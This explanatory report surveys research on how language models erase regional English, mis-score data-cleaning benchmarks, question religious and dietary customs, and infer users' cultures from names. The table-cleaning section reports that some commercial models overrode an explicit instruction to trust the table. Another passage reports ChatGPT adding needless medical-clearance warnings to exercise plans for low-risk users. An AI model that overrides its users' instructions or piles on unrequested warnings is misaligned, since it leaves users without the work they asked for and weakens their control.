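Indian, Singaporean and Nigerian English have conventions of their own. In Indian English, "kindly do the needful" is a polite request to take whatever action is necessary, and to "prepone" a meeting is to move it to an earlier time. Navneet, Chandra and Zhang (2026), in *When AI Writes, Whose Voice Remains?*, tested whether such expressions survive when a model improves a text. They compiled a list of 108 markers, as they call these expressions, and sorted them into vocabulary, grammar and politeness.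 They then gave 1,490 emails, social media posts and news articles to five small open models, with three different prompts:

- *Baseline:* correct the grammar and make the text sound more professional.
- *Neutral:* make the text clearer and fix its grammar.
- *Preservation:* do the same as in the neutral prompt, but keep regional expressions and the writer's cultural voice.

A program counted a marker as erased if the output no longer contained it. With the baseline prompt, the models erased 71.5% of the politeness markers, 56.3% of the grammatical ones and 37.1% of the vocabulary. For example, "Respected sir" became "Hello" and "kindly" became "please". A request to sound more professional probably affects tone most, so this order is not surprising.

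The study reports an average erasure rate of 10.26% across all prompts, but it also reports that the models erased 53.1% of marker instances (1,657 out of 3,120) with the baseline prompt. The choice of prompt explains little of the difference, because the average rate for the baseline prompt alone was 11.56%.

The discrepancy probably arises because the average includes texts with nothing to erase. The paper's method calls for leaving such texts out, and the paper describes every text as containing at least one marker. But it counts only 624 markers in the 1,490 texts, so at least 866 texts had none. The average for each prompt covers 7,450 outputs, exactly 1,490 texts multiplied by five models, so no texts were left out. Those without a marker must have counted as texts in which the model erased nothing. The two figures are consistent if about 22% of the texts, or roughly 320, contained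 markers, since 53.1% of 22% is about 11.7%.

For someone who wants to know whether "kindly do the needful" will still be there after polishing, 53.1% is the more useful figure. The 10.26% mostly reflects how many ordinary texts were in the collection. (It also doesn't quite match the paper's own results for the three prompts, which average 9.7%.)

The preservation prompt reduced the average rate from 11.56% to 8.21%, a relative reduction of 29%. The extra texts don't distort this comparison much, because the same ones appear under every prompt. If the reduction was similar for individual markers, the models would still have erased about 38% of them. Much of the improvement came from not asking for a more professional text, because the neutral prompt, which doesn't mention culture, also reduced the rate, to 9.34%. Asking the model to preserve regional expressions reduced erasure by only 12%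 compared with the neutral prompt.

A more forceful method worked better. In a trial on 200 texts, the researchers marked the regional expressions in advance and constrained the models to copy them, which reduced erasure by 47%. But someone has to know which expressions to protect, and that is difficult when a name or custom is unfamiliar.

No speakers of Indian, Singaporean or Nigerian English judged the results. Navneet and colleagues used another model to check whether markers had survived, and they acknowledge that this is no substitute. A missing marker shows that the model changed a regional form, but only the writer can say whether the change was unwelcome. Some speakers of these varieties may themselves regard expressions on the list, such as "discuss about", as mistakes. Others might want "kindly do the needful" changed in a letter to a reader in London.

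Erasure rates also varied widely between models. With the baseline prompt, Mistral 7B averaged 20.5% and Qwen3 8B averaged 3.5%. However, Qwen3's outputs were the least similar in meaning to the originals, so its low rate may not reflect careful editing. A model that repeated the original text before rewriting it would also appear to have preserved every marker. The study did not test any large commercial assistants.

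### When people accept or repair the wording

Nobody could reject a change in those experiments, but people could in an earlier study, *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2025; preprint 2024). The researchers recruited 60 people in India and 58 in the United States. Each person wrote in English about a favourite food, celebrity and festival, and then wrote an email asking a manager for two weeks' leave. About half of the Americans and three-fifths of the Indians saw suggestions from GPT-4o as they typed and could accept or ignore them.

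The autocomplete suggestions made Indian participants write more like Americans. They influenced which foods people wrote about, for example, and led some to describe Indian food and festivals as if to an outsider. They also saved the American participants more time than the Indian participants. Autocomplete offers words before the writer has chosen any, so this shows the effect of a default, not of a correction. It does show that a right to refuse may not be enough, since the Indian participants could have ignored every suggestion.

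Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, reversed the roles and asked 81 people to revise drafts that a model had written for personal occasions, including wedding vows, eulogies and condolence letters. The researchers examined about a fifth of the revised texts and found that some people had added explicitly religious language to eulogies and condolence letters. One reported using words from a traditional Church of England eulogy. Others changed American conventions to British ones.

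The model wrote these drafts from short lists of details, so there was no earlier letter from which it could have removed religious language. It had only left out something that these writers considered normal. The study doesn't report how many people made such additions, but it suggests that some groups have more work to do before a draft is fit to send.

People may also stop revising too soon. By an automatic measure of style, the revised texts were still closer to the model's writing than to the participants' own. Yet the participants thought these texts represented their style just as well as texts they had written without help. The measure may detect features that people don't care about, or people may not notice what the model has changed. If they don't notice, asking users to check a polished text will catch fewer false corrections than one might hope.

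### Rare values in a table

Data cleaning means finding and repairing wrong values in a table, such as a customer list. Names and dates in a table often have no sentence around them, so there is less evidence that an unusual form is intentional. *Ensembling LLM-Induced Decision Trees for Explainable and Robust Error Detection* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes two older approaches. Statistical methods look for values that differ from the rest of a column, and may flag values that are rare but legitimate. Rule-based methods check each value against a required format or range.

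Suppose a company's customer list has a column for year of birth, and a woman in Bangkok has entered 2524, the Buddhist Era year for 1981. A statistical method will flag the entry because nearly all the others begin with 19 or 20, and so will a rule against future dates. The flag does little harm and may be useful, because a column that mixes calendars will produce wrong ages. But if the cleaner assumes a typing error and looks for the nearest plausible year, it may change one digit and enter 2024, recording a woman in her forties as a toddler. A check for missing values will likewise flag the empty surname box of a customer who has only one name.

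Language models ought to do better, because they may recognise 2524 as a Thai year. But the usual definition of success can still count a valid form as an error. Wang and colleagues define an error as any cell that differs from the clean version of the table. One of their examples is the birth date 15/06/1981, a valid date that counts as an error because the column should have the year first. The rule is sensible if the company wants a uniform column, but a program that learns from such examples learns to treat the day-first format as a mistake.

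### When a model knows better than the table

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2027, the year of the journal volume), in *Cleaning or Recalling?*, tested eight language models on tables of hospitals, films and beers. They wanted to know how much of a model's success came from recognising the entries, so they replaced familiar names with invented ones and kept the errors in the same positions. In the hospital table, most errors were a letter or digit replaced by an "x".

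When repairing the columns with names and locations, DeepSeek-V4-Pro had an F1 score of 0.88 with real hospitals and 0.16 with names made of random syllables. Some of the drop was unavoidable, because nothing in the table could reveal a missing digit in an invented phone number. The score for finding the damaged cells fell less, from 1.0 to 0.73. This score combines missed errors with false alarms, so it does not measure how often the model flagged an invented name that was intact. Still, a model that cleans data on famous hospitals well may do much worse on a list of people it has never encountered.

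Familiarity can also cause false corrections. The researchers assigned new directors to films the models knew. For example, they listed Stanley Kubrick as the director of *Taken* (2008), which Pierre Morel directed. They asked the models to clean the table without changing correct cells, and counted the assigned directors as correct. The four commercial models replaced between 68% and 100% of these directors with the real ones. When the researchers told them to trust the table over their world knowledge, GPT-6.1-Sol replaced none of the 57 directors, but the other three still replaced between 10 and 23.

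Most people would want a false film credit corrected, so the first result is hard to count as a failure. The second is more troubling because the models overrode an explicit instruction. The effect was much weaker for other facts. No model replaced more than 14% of the cities assigned to breweries, or more than about 4% of those assigned to hospitals.

In a related test, the researchers changed one vowel in a film's name, turning *Taken* into *Takun*. DeepSeek-V4-Pro restored the real name 91% of the time. That correction is right if "Takun" is a typing error. The experiment did not include people's names, but it suggests a risk for anyone whose name is one letter away from a more famous one.

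### The answers in the Rayyan benchmark

All these scores depend on the reference table, the supposedly clean version, being right. Yang and colleagues checked this for Rayyan, a public benchmark of 1,000 biomedical article records that researchers use to compare data cleaners. Its reference differs from the table to be cleaned in 948 cells, and most of the differences look like damage from a spreadsheet, which can convert entries to dates automatically.

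| Field | Value to be cleaned | Reference answer | What the record should show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 1/1/13 | 1/13/01 | a date in 2013 |
| Pages | 70-6 | Jun-70 | pages 70 to 76 |
| Journal number (ISSN) | Mar-22 | 22-Mar | 0003-3022 |

Dates account for 722 of the 948 differences, and all 722 follow the same pattern. The original gives the month, day and two-digit year. The reference reorders these as day, year and month, so an American reader would misread its 1/13/01 as 13 January 2001. A cleaner that leaves the original date unchanged loses marks for missing an error. A spreadsheet has also apparently converted the page numbers 70-6 to June 1970.

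The journal number is wrong in both versions. A spreadsheet probably treated 0003-3022 as March 3022 and shortened it to Mar-22, and something later reversed the two parts. DeepSeek-V4-Pro restored the real number, which matches the record in PubMed, the main index of medical research. It received no credit because the expected answer was 22-Mar.

To estimate how widespread the problem was, the researchers sampled 279 of the 948 cells, looked up the articles in PubMed by title, and found a match for 152. Among the 44 matched dates, 42 of the values to be cleaned had the right year of publication, and 43 of the reference values had the wrong one. The researchers weighted the results to reflect all the types of difference and estimated that about 95% of the reference values failed the check. This estimate assumes that the articles without a match resemble the others. It also assumes that the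 date field refers to publication, which the benchmark's documentation doesn't confirm. Even so, the matches strongly suggest that most of the dates to be cleaned were already right and most of the reference dates were wrong.

The effect on scores is severe. TabClean, a system that uses a language model to write cleaning programs, had an F1 score of 0.71 on Rayyan, and 434 of its 461 credited repairs (94%) reproduced the damaged date pattern. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, working directly on the table without examples, scored 0.002.

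The comparison is not fair, because the two systems worked from slightly different versions of the table and TabClean had labelled examples. The result also does not show that TabClean would damage dates elsewhere, since it may only have learned the pattern in its examples. But anyone who chose a cleaner by its score on Rayyan would favour one that turns correct dates into wrong ones.

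## Do assistants question religious, dietary and social customs?

A researcher who doubts a date in the Rayyan table can look up the article in PubMed, but no similar reference shows what a Jain household cooks or how long a family mourns. Two observant members of the same community may give different answers. An assistant can also be right to question a custom, because some customs carry health risks that an unfamiliar date, such as the year 2569 on a letter, does not. For example, a person who takes insulin and eats nothing from dawn to sunset may fall ill.

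When an assistant makes a false correction about a custom, it usually questions the practice, argues against it or gives an answer that ignores it, such as a recipe with onion for a user who avoids onion. It seldom changes the user's words. The opposite failure is a missed error, in which the assistant goes along with a plan without mentioning a real danger.

### Three requests

| Request | Helping within the practice | A relevant safety fact | Treating the practice as the problem |
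|---|---|---|---|
| A lentil dish for a Jain guest, without onion or garlic | Season it with cumin and asafoetida, a strong-smelling resin | Many brands of asafoetida contain wheat flour, which matters if the guest has coeliac disease | "It will taste flat, so add a little garlic powder" |
| A meeting plan that avoids Sabbath hours | End Friday's meetings well before sunset | If the team handles emergencies, somebody else must be on call | "Could she make an exception for the launch?" |
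| A Ramadan meal plan for someone who takes insulin | Plan meals before dawn and after sunset, and list questions about doses for the clinic | Insulin without food can cause dangerously low blood sugar, so the user must know when to break the fast | "Fasting is unhealthy. Have you considered not doing it?" |

Many Jains avoid onions, garlic and other vegetables that grow underground, because pulling one up kills the whole plant and the small creatures around it. Substituting shallots or potatoes can therefore fail, since shallots are a kind of onion and potatoes also grow underground. Some Jains do eat potatoes, while others also avoid eating after sunset, so an assistant may have good reason to ask what a Jain guest eats, but it has no such reason to ask whether the guest could eat a little garlic.

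The Jewish Sabbath begins shortly before sunset on Friday and ends after nightfall on Saturday, so its hours depend on the season and the place. In London, a Friday meeting at four in the afternoon is fine in June but too late in December. A call at noon in New York on a December Friday takes place at seven in the evening in Jerusalem, more than two hours into the Sabbath. An assistant that blocks out only Saturday will miss both conflicts. Most meeting plans involve no danger, so the assistant has nothing to warn about. A hospital rota does need cover during the Sabbath, but the assistant should help find another doctor without questioning the one who observes it.

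The Ramadan request is the hardest of the three because some warning is clearly right. Insulin taken without food can push blood sugar too low, but cutting the dose too far can let it rise too high. Islam exempts people with serious illnesses from the fast, though many people with diabetes choose to fast anyway. Because the exemption is part of Islam, an assistant can mention it without arguing against fasting.

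### Where a warning becomes a false correction

One way to tell a safety warning from an objection to a custom is to change the reason for a practice and keep the risk the same. For example, a person who takes insulin might fast for Ramadan or before an operation. An assistant should warn about low blood sugar in both cases. If it warns only the surgical patient, it has missed a danger in the Ramadan request.

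The same comparison can expose a false correction. Suppose one healthy adult plans to fast for Ramadan and another plans to skip breakfast and lunch to lose weight. If the assistant warns only the person observing Ramadan that going without food is unhealthy, the religious reason seems to have triggered the warning. This test only works for risks that both plans share. A Ramadan fast also excludes water, so a remark about dehydration in hot weather would be fair.

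The wording of a warning also matters. An assistant that says "Insulin without food can cause low blood sugar" is responding to something the user said about their health, while "Fasting can be dangerous" is a comment on the custom that it could make to anyone who fasts. None of the studies described below makes this kind of matched comparison.

### Advice on fasting with diabetes

*AI Chatbots as a source of Ramadan medication management advice for patients* (Alomair, Alsuwayq and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct recent evidence on the Ramadan request. In March 2026, the researchers put 23 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot. Each question gave a patient's age, type of diabetes, medicines and doses, and asked how to adjust the treatment for Ramadan. The researchers asked every question in English and Arabic on two days, two weeks apart, and compared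 the 276 answers with an international guideline on diabetes and Ramadan.

Of these answers, 77% agreed fully with the guideline, 12% agreed in part, and 11% contradicted it or contained harmful advice. The contradictory or harmful answers made up 19 of the 138 in Arabic and 11 of the 138 in English, but the study found no statistically significant difference between the languages or between the chatbots. Repeating a question two weeks later produced the same accuracy score only 67% of the time.

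The study tested the accuracy of the advice and did not measure whether the chatbots objected to fasting, so it offers only indirect evidence on that question. The accuracy score depended on correct doses and times, so an answer that only urged the patient not to fast would probably have scored badly in most cases. The chatbots therefore seem to have given advice that accommodated fasting most of the time, though they may also have raised objections.

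The safety scores are harder to interpret. Because 91% of the answers received the top safety score, at least four of the 30 that were harmful or contradicted the guideline must have received it too. The person who scored the answers also knew which chatbot had written each one. (The paper places the questions just before Ramadan 1447, but 1 and 15 March 2026 both fell within it.)

Alomair and colleagues cite a study of 131 people with diabetes who fasted. Half of them were at very high risk, but none needed hospital treatment. This is some evidence against telling everyone with diabetes that they must not fast. It is only weak evidence that fasting is safe, because a group of that size could have no hospital cases even if the true rate were 2%.

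*Impact of ChatGPT on Diabetes Mellitus Self-Management Among Patients in Saudi Arabia*, an interview study, includes an example of ChatGPT fitting its advice around a patient's fasting. The patient had asked for an exercise plan, and ChatGPT suggested brisk walks after iftar, the meal at sunset, instead of during the hours of fasting. The patient found this practical. This is one person's recollection, so it shows only that such answers occur.

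An assistant may also warn somebody who fasts because it warns everyone. The review *Applications of large language models in cardiovascular disease* describes two studies in which ChatGPT's exercise plans often overemphasised safety and recommended medical clearance even for people at low risk. Frequent warnings on one subject don't guarantee the necessary ones on another. In another study in the review, Bing Chat's advice on what to do about a heart attack often left out essential steps, such as calling an ambulance.

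### Is it rude to finish your plate?

Most of the benchmarks on customs test what a model knows, or how it judges the behaviour of people in a story. Rao, Yerukola and colleagues (2024), in *NormAd*, tested judgement. They had GPT-4 write short stories based on etiquette rules from the Cultural Atlas, an Australian educational website, and kept 2,633 of them, covering 75 countries. In one story, Michael clears his plate at a friend's dinner party to show how much he enjoyed the meal. The model has to say whether this was acceptable, and it can answer yes, no or neutral. It sees one of three kinds of context:

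- *Country:* Egypt.
- *Country and value:* Egypt, and appreciation for the host's effort.
- *Rule:* a guest should leave a little food on the plate to show that there was plenty.

The expected answer is no. The leading models of the time, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B, judged 51% to 56% of the stories correctly when given only the country, and 59% to 63% when also given the value. When the models were given the rule, GPT-4 scored 88% and Mistral 82%, while two graduate students scored 96%. GPT-4 may have had an advantage because it was judging stories it had written.

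These models are now old, but their mistakes are relevant to false correction. They did better when the behaviour in a story was acceptable than when somebody had broken a rule. Rao and colleagues suspect a general tendency to agree. If so, these models were more likely to accept bad manners than to condemn good ones, though critics of assistants might expect the opposite.

The models also did badly on neutral stories, in which the action neither follows nor breaks the rule. They averaged 42% even when they could see the rule, compared with 98% for the students. *When "Neutral" Means Irrelevant* (Singh, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) shows that the low scores are partly due to the benchmark itself, which requires a model to decide whether a rule applies to the action and, if it does, whether the action follows it.

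In one story set in Mexico, Alex offers lunch to a friend who has arrived unexpectedly. The expected answer is "neutral" because the rule for this story is about complimenting the food. A model given only the country cannot infer that rule, so "yes" would be a sensible answer. Singh and colleagues found that, given only the country, models were near chance at deciding whether a rule applied but well above chance at deciding whether the behaviour followed it.

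This limits the conclusions that the low scores support. The original design called for equal numbers of yes, no and neutral stories, so a model that judged every yes and no story correctly but missed every neutral one would score only about 67%. When Singh and colleagues asked about the two decisions separately, frontier models could distinguish them, but small open models could not.

A high score would not be entirely reassuring either, because cultural knowledge could itself cause false corrections. The Cultural Atlas describes the dominant customs of each country, but people within a country differ. An assistant that had learned the Egyptian rule thoroughly might tell an Egyptian who always clears his plate that he is being rude.

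### Customs with more than one right answer

*CulturalBench* (Chiu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) tested cultural knowledge with 1,696 questions about 45 countries and regions. One question is what Singaporeans usually use to reserve seats (a packet of tissues). In the easy version, the model chooses one of four options. In the hard version, it marks each option true or false and has to get all four right. OpenAI's o1, the best of 29 models, scored 90% on the easy version and 61% on the hard one, while people scored 92%.

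A model can get some of the easy questions right without knowing the custom. A program that ignored the question and picked the option most closely associated with the country's name scored 40%, compared with 25% for random guessing.

The questions with several right answers come closest to testing for false correction. For example, Chinese people eat with both chopsticks and spoons, so a model that marks the spoon as false rejects a valid practice. On the hard version of the test, models averaged 50% on questions with one right answer and 21% on those with several, while human participants' scores differed by only six points. Chiu and colleagues conclude that models tend to settle on a single typical answer.

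These models are also old, though *Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés* (2026) still cites their scores, while arguing that such general questions can themselves express stereotypes. Newer models had similar trouble judging options separately in *CultureForest*, the test of customs described above.

CulturalBench also leaves out the most disputed practices, because Chiu and colleagues kept a question only if at least four of five local people agreed on an answer. Myung, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *BLEnD*, preserved more of the disagreement. They collected answers from five local people in each of 16 countries and regions to the same 500 questions, such as what preschool children commonly eat as a snack. On average, only about three of the five gave the most common answer. In the short-answer test, a model's answer counted as right if it matched any of the local people's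 answers.

In 2024, models averaged 79% on questions in English about the United States and 12% on questions in Amharic about Ethiopia. *SemEval-2026 Task 7* (Ousidhoum, Myung and colleagues, 2026) reports the most recent results, from a competition with new questions for more languages and regions. The winning short-answer system searched a collection of cultural information and passed the relevant parts to GPT-5.2. It averaged 59.5%, the same as GPT-4.1 without the added information. The winning system's scores ranged from 32% for questions in Moroccan Arabic to 82% for questions in English about Singapore.

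The best multiple-choice system scored 95%, so the format makes a large difference. The short-answer scores are probably too low, because a program accepts only close matches to the local people's words. Human markers scored one team's Persian answers 18 points higher than the program did. The scores on the older BLEnD questions may be too high, because some models could have seen those questions in training. Two teams had perfect scores for China on that set.

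All of these test knowledge. A model that doesn't know when Moroccans usually eat dinner can still plan a meal for the time the user gives.

### A drink after prayer

In *Having Beer after Prayer?*, Naous, Ryan and colleagues (2023) gave models unfinished Arabic sentences to complete. Some models suggested alcoholic drinks even when the sentence mentioned Islamic prayer. In everyday Arabic, going for a drink usually means coffee or tea.

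To measure such choices, the researchers built a benchmark called CAMeL from 628 prompts based on social media posts and lists of more than 20,000 Arab and Western names, dishes, drinks, clothes and places. In one prompt, a writer praises her own Arab cooking and continues "today I made", followed by a gap. For every possible pair of one Western and one Arab dish, a program checks which the model considers more probable:

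score = 100 × pairs in which the Western dish is more probable ÷ all pairs

With 50 dishes of each kind, there are 2,500 pairs. A score of 0 means the model always preferred the Arab dish, and 50 means it had no overall preference.

Even when the prompt had a clear Arab context, the models' average scores were mostly between 40 and 60, where 50 means no preference. Scores were about the same for prompts with no cultural context, so the context seems to have had little effect. Naous and colleagues describe the scores as a noticeable preference for Western things, which seems less exact. Adding a few Arab examples to the prompt lowered the scores of most models.

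One likely cause is the text that models learn from. Of the six collections of Arabic text the researchers examined, Arabic Wikipedia was the most Western, because many of its articles discuss Western subjects. A model can therefore learn Western defaults from text entirely in Arabic.

The models in this study date from 2024 or earlier. The experiment tested what they supplied by default, because the writer had not yet named a drink. The condolence letters without religious language similarly reflected a default. Among the three requests, the closest equivalent would be an assistant adding wine to a recipe for a Muslim user who had not mentioned alcohol.

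### Tests that grade advice by religion

Newer tests such as *CRISP* (2026) grade open-ended advice. *CRISP* has 222 questions about what to do in a particular cultural situation. GPT-5.6 Sol scores each answer from 1 to 5 by comparing it with the relevant norm. To check these scores, the researchers had people rate some of the answers too. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, people's agreement with one another was 0.70, and their agreement with the model was 0.73. The model is therefore about as reliable a grader as another person, though people disagree somewhat about which advice suits a culture.

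The grading instructions in *LUCid* (2026), a paper on assistants that adapt to individual users, come closer to testing for false correction. Under them, a model marks an answer as a mismatch if it conflicts meaningfully with the likely norms of the user's religion on matters such as food, alcohol, modesty and holidays. The answer also should not dismiss or mock the user's values. A recipe with garlic for a Jain user should fail, and so should a reply that belittled the restriction. But the instructions don't cover medical risk, so an answer that encouraged a dangerous fast could pass.

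*SEA-Guard* (2026), a paper on safety filters for Southeast Asia, treats bad advice on religious food rules as a harm in its own right. It sorts requests in Singapore by how much damage a poor answer could do. The mildest group includes asking for a restaurant without mentioning a diet, and the most serious includes requests that could lead a model to contradict religious practice directly.

One set of rules can cover both respect and safety. Sample policies in *PAM* (2025), a paper on training content filters, require answers to respect halal and kosher rules where relevant and to point out possible allergens. An assistant can satisfy similar rules for the Jain guest by recommending asafoetida and mentioning the wheat flour.

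A grader that knows only the user's religion may still apply the wrong rule. Three of the four main Sunni schools of law generally permit prawns, while scholars of the fourth, the Hanafi school, are divided. An assistant that questioned prawns on a halal menu in Indonesia, where most Muslims follow the Shafi'i school, would make a false correction, though the same question might be useful to a Hanafi diner.

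*Sacred or Synthetic?* (2025) tested whether models could give Islamic rulings according to each of these schools. GPT-4o was the most accurate, but Gemini and the Arabic-centred model Fanar were better at recognising when not to answer. Every model did worse in Arabic than in English. *Jais 2* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic-centred models, includes a test of 1,597 multiple-choice questions on Arab cooking, with a category for religious rules. Neither test shows whether a model would challenge a user who had already explained what they eat.

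### Imposing a norm or overlooking a risk

The complaint that assistants impose secular or Western norms is partly about social advice. In *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation*, Won and Hu (2026) put 600 questions about family, friends, relationships and work to eight models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. For each question, the model had to choose whether to confront the other person, withdraw, or redirect the conflict, for example through compromise or mediation.

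| How the model received the question | Confront | Redirect | Withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| In English | 34.1% | 52.0% | 13.9% |
| Translated into one of 12 other languages | 28.8% | 57.6% | 13.5% |
| In English, with an instruction to answer as a native speaker of one of those languages | 32.3% | 53.4% | 14.3% |

The models recommended confrontation more often in English. Telling them to answer as, for example, a native Korean speaker removed only about a third of the difference. These results are consistent with the complaint but far from proof, because the differences are small, the questions came from an English-language forum, and no native speakers judged which advice suited them better. The study was also not about religious customs.

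Rao and colleagues, who built NormAd, recommend that assistants adapt to users' stated preferences instead of imposing a culture's norms on them. This works well for the Jain recipe and the Sabbath, where the user has stated the practice and following it does no harm. It also keeps assistants from imposing Egyptian norms on the Egyptian who likes to clear his plate.

The reply to the complaint is that deference can hide danger or pressure on someone. A more respectful tone would not have made the harmful answers about diabetes medicines safer. In an arranged marriage, families typically introduce the couple, who then decide whether to marry. If a woman asks for help with a profile for her parents to send to other families, an assistant that warns her about forced marriage is treating an ordinary custom as a sign of abuse. But if she adds that her parents have set a date and she is afraid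 to refuse, the problem is the lack of consent, and the assistant should tell her where to get help.

Sometimes the person at risk is someone other than the user. A father might ask how to persuade his teenage son, who takes insulin, to keep the Ramadan fast. Simply doing what the father asks would ignore the son's wishes and the danger to his health. The assistant should explain the risk and say that they need to involve a doctor. It can add that Islam exempts people who are seriously ill, which the father may find easier to accept than a purely medical objection.

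## Can an assistant infer a user's conventions without stereotyping?

An assistant would avoid many of the mistakes described so far if users said which conventions they follow, but they rarely do. An assistant that ignores cultural cues (details in a conversation that suggest where the user lives or comes from) falls back on its defaults, such as prices in American dollars, while one that acts on them may assume a culture that isn't the user's. The models that Miao and colleagues tested often identified a user's country correctly but still chose the wrong unit, so detecting the cues is not enough.

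Suppose Takahiro Mori lives in São Paulo and writes to an assistant in English. Such a user is plausible, because Brazil has the largest population of Japanese descent outside Japan. His name suggests Japan, but he lives in Brazil, and an assistant may associate his English with the United States even though he could have learned it anywhere.

| | Japan | Brazil | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
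| 3 April 2026 in figures | 2026/4/3 | 3/4/2026 | 4/3/2026 |
| Fifteen hundred | 1,500 | 1.500 | 1,500 |
| Temperature | Celsius | Celsius | Fahrenheit |
| Currency | yen | reais | dollars |
| Year on official forms | often wareki | Gregorian | Gregorian |

The name justifies very little of this:

- *Name order.* Takahiro is a common Japanese given name and Mori a common surname, so the assistant can tell which is which. It has no reason to change the order to Mori Takahiro, because he has already chosen one.
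- *Units.* Metric units are right, but only because Japan and Brazil both use them. The same guess would fail for a Takahiro in Chicago.
- *Calendar.* If he mentions a lease from 2018, his name is no reason to write Heisei 30.
- *Diet.* He may cook Japanese food, Brazilian food, both or neither.

A name can be strong evidence of a user's conventions until the assistant learns something better. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 950 of every 1,000 users called Takahiro live in Japan and five live in Brazil. From the name alone, Japan is an excellent guess. Once the assistant knows that this Takahiro lives in São Paulo, only the five in Brazil are relevant, and they probably write dates as their neighbours do. His name may still be weak evidence of what his family cooks, but the assistant shouldn't plan a meal based on it.

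### How much do models read into a name?

Some assistants store facts about their users, so a name can influence an answer long after the user typed it. *Presumed Cultural Identity* (Pawar, Arora and colleagues, 2025) reports OpenAI's finding that the most common single memory was the user's name. The researchers tested what models do with that information, using 30 popular first names from each of 30 countries, taken from a dataset of Facebook users.

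Each prompt opened with the user's name and a request for help, followed by a question about food and drink, clothing, or traditions that mentioned no country. Four open models from the Llama, Aya, Mistral and DeepSeek families produced about 360,000 answers. GPT-4o mini was given a smaller set of prompts with half as many names.

Another model then judged whether each answer assumed a particular culture, looking mainly at the first suggestion. An answer with suggestions from several cultures did not count. The judge agreed with human readers on 91% of a sample of 300 answers. For each country, the researchers calculated:

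effect of the name = share of answers that favour the country, with a name from it − share that favour it, with no name

The subtraction matters because answers favoured some countries even when the user gave no name, particularly the United States, Türkiye, China and Italy, so ignoring names doesn't make an assistant neutral. The subtraction also cancels any mistakes the judge makes equally often with and without a name.

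Japanese, Korean, Indian and Russian names drew the most cultural assumptions. Brazilian, Irish and Filipino names drew more varied and generic answers. Some results for Canada, Sweden and Switzerland were negative, which means the models favoured those countries less when the user had a name from them. Only about 5% of answers across all names showed an assumption, so the problem was concentrated in certain names.

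The effect of names also varied with the type of question. Names raised the share of culturally specific answers from 0.1% to 5% for questions about clothing, and from 6.1% to 9.8% for questions about traditions. The word "tradition" had an especially strong effect, but part of this may be reasonable, since someone who asks about traditional clothes may well want a culturally specific answer.

Names that are popular in several countries show how a model handles ambiguous evidence. For Jun, 19.5% of answers favoured Japan, the highest figure for any shared name the paper lists, while 10.1% favoured China and 2.8% the Philippines. The researchers also asked the models where people with each name might come from. For 55% of Brazilian names, a model included Brazil among the possible countries but chose another when it could give only one. The figure for Canadian names was 92.5%.

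For 23% of the shared names, the country the model guessed the user was from had no connection with the cultures its suggestions favoured. A user who asks "Where do you think I'm from?" may therefore get an answer that doesn't explain why the model suggested a particular recipe.

Pawar and colleagues measured how often models made assumptions, not how often those assumptions were wrong. Their method assigns each name to the countries where it is popular, so a Japanese suggestion for Takahiro Mori would count as an assumption whether he lived in Osaka or São Paulo. They accept that some users welcome suggestions that fit their background. The models were small, and all the questions were in English. The models made new suggestions rather than editing users' text, so the study does not show whether a name makes a model more likely to alter what a user has written.

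### When users have said who they are

Takahiro could tell the assistant that he is Brazilian. *Reading Between the Prompts* (Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, 2025) tested whether a model still follows such a statement when the rest of the conversation suggests a different background. The paper studied implicit personalisation, in which a model adapts to an unconfirmed guess about the user.

The researchers scripted 14,000 conversations with three small open models. The simulated user began by stating an age group, gender, race or social class, or said nothing about themselves. The conversation then went through six rounds of questions about food, drinks, hobbies or character traits. The topics were neutral in some conversations and stereotypes of a group in others. A fondness for miso soup, for example, stood for an Asian user. The most relevant conversations combined a stated identity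 with stereotypes of a different group.

The researchers trained linear probes to see what the models had inferred. A linear probe is a simple formula that predicts, from a model's internal numbers, which group the model associates with the user. The researchers also asked the models directly ("What is my race?") and made requests where the user's background was relevant, such as asking for a story about a festival from the user's culture.

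When users had not stated a race, the probe for Gemma 2 9B indicated an Asian user in 98.8% of conversations about stereotypically Asian topics, compared with 7.4% of neutral ones. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 24.6% and zero. Yet when the researchers asked the models directly, none named the stereotyped group in more than 2% of its answers. The story request revealed more, with Llama writing about Korean street food and K-pop after one conversation about stereotypically Asian topics.

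Stating an identity reduced these effects but did not always remove them. In several kinds of conversation with Gemma where the user's stated group conflicted with the stereotyped one, including those where users said they were white, the probe indicated the stereotyped group 56% to 74% of the time and the stated group only 24% to 39%. With Llama, it indicated the wrong gender up to 38.6% of the time.

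This effect was much weaker in the models' answers. Only Gemma consistently mentioned the stereotyped group more often, and only for gender, by 8 to 26 percentage points. The study is therefore good evidence that stereotypes can compete with a stated identity inside a model, but weaker evidence that users would notice. It did not test nationality, and its cues were conversation topics, not names.

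The researchers also tried to correct the models by adjusting their internal numbers. This worked well when they pushed the models towards the identity the user had stated. For users who had stated nothing, pushing the models towards "no information" did not work well, and answers to the indirect requests mentioned the stereotyped group even more often. It may be easier to replace a model's wrong assumption with a fact than to stop it from making assumptions.

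### What can an experiment with names alone show?

Researchers often use a name to stand for an identity, which makes sense only if a model would react in much the same way to other signs of that identity. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 14.8 million prompts to Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 7B and GPT-5.2. The simulated US users were Black or white and male or female. They asked for medical, legal or salary advice where neither race nor gender should affect the answer.

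The prompts signalled identity in four ways: a first name in the assistant's memory, an explicit label such as "Black male", African American dialect, and earlier conversations by someone from the group. For each question, the researchers measured how much each cue shifted the model's answer from the one it gave with no cue. They then checked whether different cues for the same racial group shifted the same answers in the same direction. A correlation of 1 would mean the patterns of shifts matched perfectly.

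| Cues for the same racial group | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Names from different lists | 0.99 |
| Earlier conversations from different collections | 0.92 |
| Names and explicit labels | 0.84 |
| Earlier conversations and other types of cue | about 0.7 |
| Dialect and other types of cue | about 0.49 |

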